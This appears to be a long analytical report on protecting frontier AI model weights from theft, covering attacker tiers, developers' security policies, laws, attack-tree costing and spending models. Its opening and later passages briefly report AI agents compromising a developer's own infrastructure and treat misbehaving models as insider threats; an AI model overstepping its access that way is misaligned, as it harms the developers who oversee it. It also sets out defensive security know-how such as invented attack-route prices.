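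Agents that work inside a developer's systems resemble employees more than outside hackers because they begin with legitimate access, but the threat of arrest can't deter them. Their aims may have nothing to do with money or politics, so the break-even rule can't predict what they will attack. METR's investigation didn't cover a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, the kind of system developers use to train and test models. A threat model that lists only people, companies and states would leave out the attackers in both incidents.

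## Which attackers company policies and laws say must be stopped

Developers keep their full threat models confidential, so outsiders learn which attackers a company plans for mainly from its published safety policies. Most of these policies promise that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the company will protect the model's weights to a stated standard. California, New York and the European Union now expect large developers to write such policies, but they let each company choose which attackers it will defend against.

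### What five developers promise

The Anthropic row below is based on the company's July 2026 policy and August 2026 risk report. The other rows are based on 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since, because California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year.

| Developer | Attackers it promises to stop | Attackers it leaves out | What triggers the promise | Who checks |
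|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states using new chains of zero-days | A model that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | The company; a trust that oversees it may call in outsiders |
| Google DeepMind | Those matching RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model | None by name, but no ability calls for SL5 | A list of dangerous abilities | Internal councils |
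| OpenAI | None ranked; it lists controls instead | None by name | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | A staff advisory group and a board committee |
| Meta | None ranked; it promises protection against hacking and theft | None by name | A model it rates as high or critical risk | Senior managers |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication | None; the promise is general | Staff responsible for each risk |

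xAI's phrase is hard to apply to a contractor such as i-Soon, a private company that hacked for Chinese police bureaus. Naming the size of the operation, as RAND does, avoids having to decide whether such a company counts as a non-state actor.

Several of the promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google argues that strong security does much less good if only some developers adopt it. Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

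That argument is weaker for theft than for other risks. A company's security protects its weights whether or not its rivals secure theirs. It matters less only if a rival has an equally capable model that is easier to steal. That will often be the case, since the top ten models have been within about four months of one another, but the argument doesn't apply to a company that is clearly ahead.

### How Google ties abilities to RAND's levels

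Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and recommends a RAND security level for each. Google tests its models regularly and sets a warning threshold below each ability, which should give it time to improve security before a model gains that ability.

| What the model could do | Recommended level | Largest operation in the matching category |
|---|---|---|
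| Help people with modest resources cause mass harm with chemical or biological weapons | SL2 | One professional, $10,000 |
| Give substantial help with major cyber attacks | SL2 | One professional, $10,000 |
| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 | Ten professionals, $1 million, or an insider |
| Do the work of a whole AI research team | SL4 | 100 people, $10 million |

This is the clearest scheme of the five because a reader can look up what each promise means. The levels are open to dispute, because RAND puts well-funded terrorists in OC3, so SL2 would not be designed to stop the people most likely to want a model that helps with biological weapons. Google has been defending itself against state hackers since Operation Aurora, so its actual security is probably well above SL2, but the framework doesn't commit it to more than SL2.

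SL4 may also be too low for a model that can do the work of a research team. Under the assumptions in the earlier break-even table, a thief who would otherwise have to repeat a $10 billion research programme could break even on a budget of about $1 billion, which is the OC5 ceiling. A major state that wanted such a model would have good reason to make stealing it a top priority, but SL4 protects only against a major state's standard operations.

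Anthropic also settles on SL4, but only in its recommendations for the industry. It says developers of models able to automate AI research should have to argue that even teams backed by top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which would "likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plan for such models is less specific about security. Anthropic would fund ambitious research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and would log and analyse all critical development work.

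Anthropic would leave off the list of attackers that must be stopped any actor bound by a credible international safety regime, because members would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This repeats the mistake of excluding friendly governments. The NSA tapped Google's cables even though it had a legal way to get the company's data.

### How Anthropic narrowed its promise

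Anthropic protects its current models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said it would check whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" who wanted its weights. Under that policy, ASL-3 did not have to protect against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

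In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them, so the term has little to do with skill. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal a model. In Nevo's example, it would put all 50 people who can read the weights out of scope.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report keeps both exclusions. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security writer's reading of the document. Anthropic's report calls sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains "out of scope", as quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer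 can currently stop these attackers.

Anthropic excludes states only when they use new zero-day chains. Read literally, this leaves the company responsible for stopping a Russian intelligence officer who guesses a password, as Midnight Blizzard did at Microsoft. The exclusion should be this narrow, because two of the five well-documented intrusions at technology companies began with a step that a much weaker attacker could have taken.

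Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and a second person's approval for access. But it has redacted caveats on six of them, and according to ai.rud.is, readers can't tell which six. The secrecy is defensible because the caveats would help an attacker, but it means the public can't judge Anthropic's promise to protect the weights.

Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to get a model's abilities, such as distillation. The break-even rule supports this, because the most a thief will pay for the weights rises with the cost of the cheapest substitute. A developer that makes distillation harder should therefore also protect its weights better at the same time.

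Attackers within the scope of Anthropic's policy have also had some success. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach.

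Few outsiders check any of this. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, but not the section on the security of the weights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review. It did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A company that excludes some attackers from its written security commitments may still be trying to stop them. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies, which would make little sense if they had given up on stopping states.

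### What the laws require

| Text | Wording on attackers | Tier, standard or neither |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Neither |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Developers specify "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against" | Neither, but each developer must name its attackers |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Protection from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | Neither |
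| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Protection from misuse "including by sophisticated actors" | Neither |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill from June 2025 | States and other well-resourced thieves | A type of attacker, but no duty on companies |

The EU code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign must aim to protect against outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers they expect, and must take their models' abilities into account. A March 2025 draft set a minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final code dropped it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

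California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights, and to follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is a gain, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate protections" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop "OC3 operations". Anthropic handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its better-known policy isn't necessarily the text the state would enforce.

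New York's legislature originally asked for protection against "sophisticated actors", which suggested that stopping amateurs was not enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The new version closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

At the federal level, the House bill would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft. The bill names the strongest attackers but places no requirements on AI developers. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 directed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, but these apply only to its suppliers. No federal law requires frontier developers in general to withstand any particular attacker. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to" (Mehta,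 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Faisal writes that Reuters could not verify the report. Other outlets repeated the story, but they all rely on the Financial Times article, so they don't independently confirm it.

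Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. The objection is fair, but it applies more to findings that a company meets a level than to findings that it falls short. An outside reviewer can interview former employees, study past incidents and read what a company publishes. That may be enough to show that a control is missing, and one missing control can put a company below a level. It is rarely enough to show that the controls in place work.

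"Just below SL3" could also describe very different companies. Suppose SL3 consisted of 40 controls and a company had an independent 98% chance of fully meeting each one. It would have only a 45% chance of meeting all 40, even though it was close to SL3. Another company with the same label might have no serious protection against insiders. Separate ratings for software, staff, buildings and suppliers would be more useful than a single number, though they would also show attackers which areas are weakest.

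Anthropic's rating is about what its own documents would lead a reader to expect. RAND's OC3 includes an insider with significant access, while ASL-3 excludes anyone who can get at the weights, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Readers can see this gap without access to Anthropic's systems, and they can also see that Anthropic doesn't claim to stop the strongest state operations. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which attackers the company must stop, so its rating can't be checked in the same way.

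### Should a law name a tier?

The best argument for naming a specific attacker that companies must stop is that each company could no longer choose one it already knows it can stop. It would also give "secure" the same meaning at every company, which is why RAND built its security-level scale. Companies could no longer use their competitors' inaction as an excuse. Anthropic argues that outside bodies should decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and its recommendations to the industry already refer to SL4.

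A regulator could partly verify compliance with SL3 by hiring ten professionals to attack a developer for several months, which would cost up to $1 million. If a company's defences would let in half of all OC3 operations, the chance that five independent tests would all fail to get in is about 3%. If the defences would let in one operation in ten, all five tests would fail 59% of the time. Testing would therefore expose bad security fairly reliably but often miss smaller weaknesses. Five tests would cost the example developer about half a percent of what it spent training its newest model.

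Verifying SL4 is much harder. A realistic test would need 100 people for a year, and the testers couldn't legally blackmail an employee or tap a telephone network. A regulator could partly make up for these limits by giving testers a planted employee's login at the start. But experts disagreed so much about OC4 that a company and its regulator could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

A tier written into law could also go out of date quickly, as the headcounts in RAND's definitions already have. To avoid this, a legislature could require protection against a level of attacker and have a regulator update its description of that level every year.

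### Nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals

American regulators have tried three approaches to this problem, and the nuclear regulator's is the closest model for a law that names a tier. The agency stages a mock attack on each power plant at least once every three years to test the plant's defenses against the design basis threat, although the operators know the dates in advance. Reactors change slowly, but a developer may rebuild its systems several times in three years, so it would need testing much more often.

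The Department of Homeland Security sorted about 3,200 chemical facilities into four tiers by the danger they posed. The tiers ranked sites rather than attackers, much as Google's framework ranks models by what they can do. Congress didn't allow the department to reject a site's plan for lacking any particular security measure, so owners had considerable freedom in how they met the standard. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, after which inspections stopped and security became voluntary.

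Hospitals and health insurers must take "reasonable and appropriate" measures to protect patients' data, but the rules don't say which attackers to defend against. This lets a small clinic spend less than a large insurer, but makes compliance hard to check. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements, none of them about physical or technical security.

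Enforcement in health care therefore comes mostly after a breach. Hackers in China stole records on almost 79 million people from the insurer Anthem, which disclosed the theft in 2015. Anthem paid the government $16 million in 2018, or about 20 cents per person. Current AI laws are closest to this approach. It suits model weights badly, because a fine three years later does not recover a stolen model or stop anyone from using it.

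Cost is a weaker objection to rules that cover only the largest companies. California's main duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But Rosen told the Financial Times that better security means isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow research. A revenue threshold spares small firms that burden but leaves a gap, because a small company may hold a strong model and a thief can choose whichever copy is easiest to steal.

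## Turning an attacker model into controls and budgets

A developer that has promised to stop criminal groups still has to decide what to buy, and in what order. The usual method has six steps:

1. List the assets and every place that holds a copy.
2. Choose the highest tier of attacker to withstand, separately for each asset.
3. Draw the routes by which that attacker could reach the asset.
4. Estimate what each route would cost the attacker.
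5. Add controls that make the cheapest route more expensive.
6. Estimate the costs again, and repeat until the cheapest route costs more than the attacker can spend.

The first step matters because copies spread. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres, that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, where a data centre's guards and locks don't protect them. The second step uses the asset's value to each likely attacker. The example developer decides to withstand OC3 now and OC4 before its next model.

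### Drawing and pricing the routes

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) argued that "security" means little until somebody asks "Secure from whom?" To answer that question, he used a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. If any one branch is enough, the attacker takes the cheapest, so the goal costs as much as that branch. If a route needs several steps, their costs add up. In a 1996 patent application, Schneier also attached times and probabilities to the branches, and listed allocating a security budget as one use.

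All prices here are invented. Using a stolen login to copy the example developer's weights would cost an attacker $300,000: $50,000 to trick an employee out of a password, $100,000 to get past the second login check, and $150,000 to reach the weights and copy them out. Recruiting an insider would cost $2 million, and breaking in through software flaws would cost $5 million.

The developer then adds two controls. Physical security keys that work only with company laptops make a stolen password almost useless, which raises the cost of the first route to $8 million. A restricted program lets staff run experiments on the weights without copying them, and anything more needs a second person's approval. An attacker would have to recruit two people, either of whom might report the attempt, so the cost of the second route rises to $6 million.

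| Route | Criminal group, before | Criminal group, after both controls | State that already holds suitable flaws, after both controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | $0.3 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Recruited insider | $2 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Software flaws | $5 million | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Cheapest route | $0.3 million | $5 million | $0.5 million |

The first control raises the cost of the cheapest route from $0.3 million to $2 million, and the second raises it to $5 million. If the developer had started with software flaws and raised the cost of that route to $20 million, a thief could still have got in for $0.3 million. RAND likewise says that extra spending against one group of attack vectors doesn't make up for a gap in another.

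The last column shows why O'Reilly's *An Alternative* recommends pricing the tree for every type of attacker the defender realistically expects. For a state that already holds the flaws, the two controls raise the cost of the cheapest route only from $0.3 million to $0.5 million. A resentful engineer who already has access pays nothing. RAND puts such engineers in OC3, so the developer can't claim to withstand OC3 just because every route costs an outsider more than $1 million.

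The prices also leave out the chance of success. If the $300,000 route works 10% of the time and the attacker can keep trying, it costs $3 million per theft on average. A $2 million route that works 80% of the time costs $2.5 million per theft, so the developer should close that one first.

### What the MITRE catalogues add

An attack tree contains only the routes its creators thought of. MITRE's public ATT&CK catalogue helps fill the gaps by listing techniques that intruders have used in real attacks, grouped by purpose, such as getting in, gaining more powerful accounts and taking data out. Many entries name groups that used the technique and suggest ways to block or detect it. A security team could match each step of Midnight Blizzard's route through Microsoft to an entry, then check whether its own systems would have stopped or at least recorded that step.

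ATLAS, a companion catalogue to ATT&CK, covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning training data or extracting a model through its query interface. Neither catalogue includes the cost of each technique. ATT&CK deals mainly with what intruders do on computers, so developers need another list, such as RAND's 38 attack vectors, to cover bribery, planted staff and burglary. RAND drew on both catalogues but arranged its list differently, to focus on the theft of weights and avoid extra terminology for outsiders.

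### Why waiting is risky

Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled the same cycle as a game with 25 possible attacks. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack if it is profitable, and the defender decides what to protect next. The defender knows what defences cost but can only guess what attacks cost.

Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be rational to put off some security spending until attacks reveal the weak points. In their model, at moderate uncertainty, a defender who must buy everything upfront buys 12 defences and earns a 31% return on them. A defender who can add more later starts with nine, suffers attacks in 6% of rounds and earns 53%. If uncertainty is high, the defender who must buy everything upfront buys nothing. Similarly, when British banks introduced cards with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, but thieves moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without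 the card.

The advice to wait doesn't suit model weights. In the game, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can learn from it without losing much. But a developer can lose the whole model in one theft. It can get similar information more safely by hiring testers to find the cheapest way in. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code.

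### How much to spend

The tree shows what to fix first but not when to stop. The best-known answer comes from a 2002 paper by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland. Their model uses these quantities:

- *L* is the firm's loss if a breach happens.
- *v* is the chance of a breach with no further spending, so *vL* is the expected loss.
- *z* is the extra spending on security.
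- *S(z)* is the chance of a breach that remains after that spending.

The firm chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit:

[*v* − *S(z)*] × *L* − *z*

A developer should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of *S(z)*, the best amount is never more than *vL/e*, or about 37% of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many more functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*.

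If the example developer faces a 5% yearly chance of losing $1 billion, its expected loss is $50 million a year, so it should spend at most about $18 million. The right amount may be lower. If the first $5 million halves the risk, the next $5 million cuts it to a third of its original level, and so on, the best amount to spend is $10.8 million, which leaves a 1.6% chance of a breach. Spending $18.4 million would cost another $7.6 million and reduce the expected loss by only $5.1 million.

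The 37% limit depends on each extra dollar buying less protection than the one before, which is not the case with the three routes. Against a criminal group willing to spend $4 million, the login control alone gives no protection, because the $2 million insider route stays open. Adding the second control stops the group. With some other forms of *S(z)*, the optimal spending can approach the whole expected loss.

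The 5% is also a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. Even if every theft became public, three years without a theft at five developers would be consistent with a yearly risk as high as 18% per developer. At 18%, the developer's limit would be $66 million.

Gordon and Loeb's formula also treats the attacker as a fixed risk, although attackers respond to defences. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) includes that response. Depending on the cost of finding and repairing weaknesses, the defender does best by deterring the attacker outright, by investing even though attacks continue, or by investing nothing more. Deterrence is worthwhile only if better detection is cheap enough compared with the loss. Faster repair can help even if it doesn't make break-ins less frequent.

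### Harm to others

Farrow (2016) notes in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that *L* is the loss to the firm. If somebody used the stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the damage would fall on other people and would not be counted in *L*.

Suppose a theft would cost the example developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. At a 5% yearly risk, the expected loss to society is $550 million and the 37% limit is about $202 million, 11 times the developer's own limit. Under the same assumption about how spending reduces risk, the best amount for society is about $47 million. A developer that spends $10.8 million is acting sensibly for its shareholders but spending less than a quarter of that amount.

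Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a war, which would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. He adds that a company that alone pays for much stronger security falls behind its rivals. Both problems lead to calls for public money to pay for the protection that benefits outsiders, or for legal duties that would make rivals share the cost. Thiergart suggested rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level.

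### What changes between SL3, SL4 and SL5

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |
| Weights | Central storage, which staff reach only through a restricted program | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except when serving customers |
| What the defences rely on | Well-tested software with little exposed to attack | Hardware, at every critical point | Formally verified hardware, and suppliers that are extremely reliable or in-house |
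| People | Few with access, and a programme to detect insiders | Occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors | Supervision of everyone who enters, protection for key staff |

In the worked example, the security keys belong to SL2 and the restricted program to SL3. The remaining route, through software flaws, is the kind that calls for SL4 controls. At that level, RAND wants so little software exposed that people can check all of it, often by hand. Its experts expected this to reduce convenience and productivity much more than the earlier levels would.

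Extra layers of defense help only if they fail independently. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each one, two layers let in 9% of attempts, four let in 0.8% and eight let in less than 0.01%. But if all eight rely on the same component, one flaw in it may open them all.

RAND's experts disagreed about some of the most expensive measures. Some thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data would severely disrupt ordinary work.

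RAND advises finishing one security level before paying for the next, except that a company that has to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest items early.

### What SL5 requires years ahead

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the items that a developer can't add at short notice. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

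Building requirements come first. Rooms that hold protected systems need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, generally without windows, and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. Racks that hold the weights must cut radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, to stop anyone outside from reading the computers' emissions.

Chips take longer still, because manufacturers have to design in the security features before production. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that block the host computer from accessing their memory, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor for part of this protection, and vendors don't claim that current commercial products withstand physical attack.

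Staff vetting also takes time to build. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and requires two people from the highest level to be present in protected rooms at all times. Private companies can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government, and the group doesn't know whether company vetting can ever be good enough. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely employers can monitor staff.

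The draft puts the weights in enclaves, small isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if every other control fails. At about half a megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take a year to leak. The same limit allows roughly 16,000 tokens a second, enough for perhaps 300 people reading answers at the same time, which could serve a research team but not a public chatbot. The draft therefore covers a developer's internal work. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could keep answering customers' questions at SL5 at all.

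The limit also means that large transfers between the company's own enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. It does not stop attacks hidden in incoming data. Thiergart and colleagues require screening outside data for these, but concede that no current method is good enough against sophisticated attackers. They also count a misbehaving AI model as an insider threat, though this version has no measures aimed specifically at one.

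### A national effort

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a two- to three-year programme covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared security operations. Research agencies would pay for tamper-resistant chips and safer software, and the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would stage realistic attacks on important AI systems every quarter.

The government would first build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. These could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The government would then build full-scale data centres, which it would own and run with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo puts their cost at "tens of billions" of dollars.

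Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't slow AI research, because companies don't have to use them until the danger justifies it. That is true of research on chips and software, but someone must commit to a building long before knowing whether the country will need it. Government ownership would also give American agencies physical control over the weights, which some developers may see as a risk.

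The 37% rule gives a rough estimate of how much harm a theft would have to cause to justify the programme. At $30 billion over ten years, or $3 billion a year, the programme would need to address an expected loss of at least $8 billion a year. If the yearly risk of theft were 5%, each theft would have to cause about $160 billion of harm. But Nevo's figure doesn't separate security from the chips and power that any large data centre needs. If security were a fifth of the total, the required harm per theft would fall to about $33 billion.

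### How firm the estimates are

| Estimate | Source | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 for algorithmic insights add little burden, level 3 fits an ordinary company, and levels 4 and 5 would reshape it | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Expert judgement, no figures |
| About 12 months from SL3 to SL5 with a top-priority government effort | Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast* | A forecast for a fictional scenario, with polls of security professionals |
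| SL5 is at least several years away | *Implications of the AI Security Gap* | One researcher's opinion |
| Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres | Nevo | An order of magnitude, no breakdown |

Dean's forecast has held up so far for the lower levels. It predicted that leading American companies would stay at SL2 until 2026 and then move to SL3, which fits the ratings reported in December 2026. This is little evidence for its estimate of 12 months to SL5. Dean also uses an easier definition, which requires a company to hold off an attacker for only two months, while RAND expects an OC5 operation to last years.

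No public source gives the cost of reaching SL3 or SL4, and the SL5 draft contains no cost estimates. The reports describe lost productivity but don't quantify it. Thiergart said that the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers waiting for approvals, running fewer kinds of experiment and having fewer colleagues to consult. It expects safety research to suffer most, because much of it needs wide access to the strongest models. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that stopping a cluster to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

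A security measure could easily cost more in lost work than in equipment. If the example developer runs a $10 billion research programme, a 1% slowdown wastes $100 million, more than five times the $18 million that the Gordon-Loeb rule allows. A company that counted only its own losses would reject a measure that slowed research that much, even if the equipment were free.

Better figures may come from trials. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers and working on cheaper designs.

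## Whether the threat, and China's part in it, is exaggerated

Critics say security firms, government agencies and AI companies have exaggerated the threat, especially from China, out of self-interest. Security firms sell protection against the attackers they describe, agencies ask for money and powers to fight them, and AI companies ask for government help and light regulation. Others reply that the public sees too little of the threat.

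### The charge of threat inflation

Political scientists call it threat inflation when elites raise more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) applied the idea to computer security and compared the debate with the run-up to the Iraq War. American officials had then grouped chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together as "weapons of mass destruction", so fear of the worst weapon spread to the more likely ones. Vice President Cheney also cited a New York Times story to support the administration's claims, although the story came from anonymous officials in that same administration.

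Brito and Watkins's main example from computer security is a 2008 report by a Washington commission that included people from the security industry. The report warned that America was losing a hidden battle and that outsiders probed Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins answered that a probe is like trying a doorknob, which any beginner can do. Similar numbers still circulate. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes hearing all over Taiwan that its government networks faced 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024. That total doesn't show how many attempts went further than a probe.

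*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says that a door somebody tries thousands of times a day is in a bad neighbourhood. The analogy is weak because automated scanners try nearly every address on the internet. The post is more convincing when it concedes that defence contractors were chasing cyber budgets but points out that researchers had discussed the problem long before the contractors arrived. It also says that demanding public statistics before paying for protection would be like demanding a count of foreign spies before funding the CIA.

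That leaves the public trusting experts whose evidence is secret, which is what went wrong over Iraq. Leaks offer a partial check. The i-Soon files confirmed that many Chinese agencies hired hackers, but they also showed modest tools and failed attempts, so they supported concern about the scale of the hacking more than about the hackers' skill. The complaint that verifiable evidence was scarce has also weakened since 2011, because SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon are well documented. However, the catastrophe predicted in the loudest warnings has not happened.

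### The race with China

Critics of AI policy make a similar charge about the idea that America and China are racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", though it acknowledges that some of them probably believe it.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, lists who gained:

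- In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was a sales pitch.
- Scale AI warned Congress about Chinese spending on military AI, and won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- Opponents of a California safety bill in 2024, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it would let China take the lead.

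*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues that the arms-race framing has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. Accusations of theft can encourage deregulation too. According to Mahmood, OpenAI accused Chinese firms of distillation in a memo to Congress titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

However, the race has been used to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to restrict chip exports, while Trump's advisers used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible. Transformer, a prominent critic of the China story, has interests of its own, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND, the institute that developed the OC scale.

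The critics have good evidence about Beijing's stated aims. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan doesn't mention artificial general intelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build artificial general intelligence would probably require.

None of this shows that China wouldn't steal a model. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China seems to be running a different race, yet may still want weights, algorithms and know-how to strengthen its own industry and weaken American influence. Chinese hackers were stealing commercial secrets years before American fears of an AI race with China emerged in 2017. The price of China's own models is a better reason to doubt that it would steal one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that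 recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Under the break-even rule, a good substitute at home lowers the amount a thief should spend on stealing a model, but it doesn't lower the value of an unreleased model that is far ahead.

Critics are right that attackers other than China get too little attention. A 2025 MIT Technology Review article, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that states can be deterred and that extremists using AI are the greater danger. Most of the break-ins at AI companies that became public in 2026 also came from elsewhere, including TeamPCP, a North Korean group and OpenAI's own agents. A developer that prepared only for China would have prepared for the wrong attackers in most of these cases, and would also have overlooked the threat from friendly governments.

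### Where "175,000 hackers" comes from

RAND wrote in 2024 that Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. It cites his testimony of 27 April 2023, in which he said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all the bureau's "cyber agents and intel analysts" worked only on China.

Converting the ratio into a headcount requires knowing how many people the FBI side includes. Wray (2024) repeated the ratio nine months later in *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, which put the bureau's cyber personnel at "over 1,000". The Cipher Brief's *Targeting FBI Budget Makes Us More Vulnerable on Cyber* quotes an FBI official who counted more than 800 cyber-trained agents.

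| People on the FBI side | Chinese hackers at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 800 (agents only) | 40,000 |
| 1,000 (cyber personnel, January 2024) | 50,000 |
| 3,500 (the number needed to reach RAND's figure) | 175,000 |

RAND may have read "intel analysts" as every analyst in the bureau, but it doesn't explain how it got its figure. Wray said "at least", so 50,000 is a minimum and the true number could be 175,000, but his testimony gives no reason to choose that number.

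Wray also didn't define "hacker". His total might include contractors, criminals who sometimes work for the state, or the cyber militias that state companies and universities organise. Margin Research's *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (2025) examined 136 militia units and found that their main task is to support the defence of networks and other critical systems. Alan Paller, the founder of a security training institute, gave a far lower estimate in Washingtonian's *Cyber Spying* (2013), guessing that 15,000 to 20,000 people hacked directly or indirectly for China's army. His guess covered only the army, and the numbers may have grown since.

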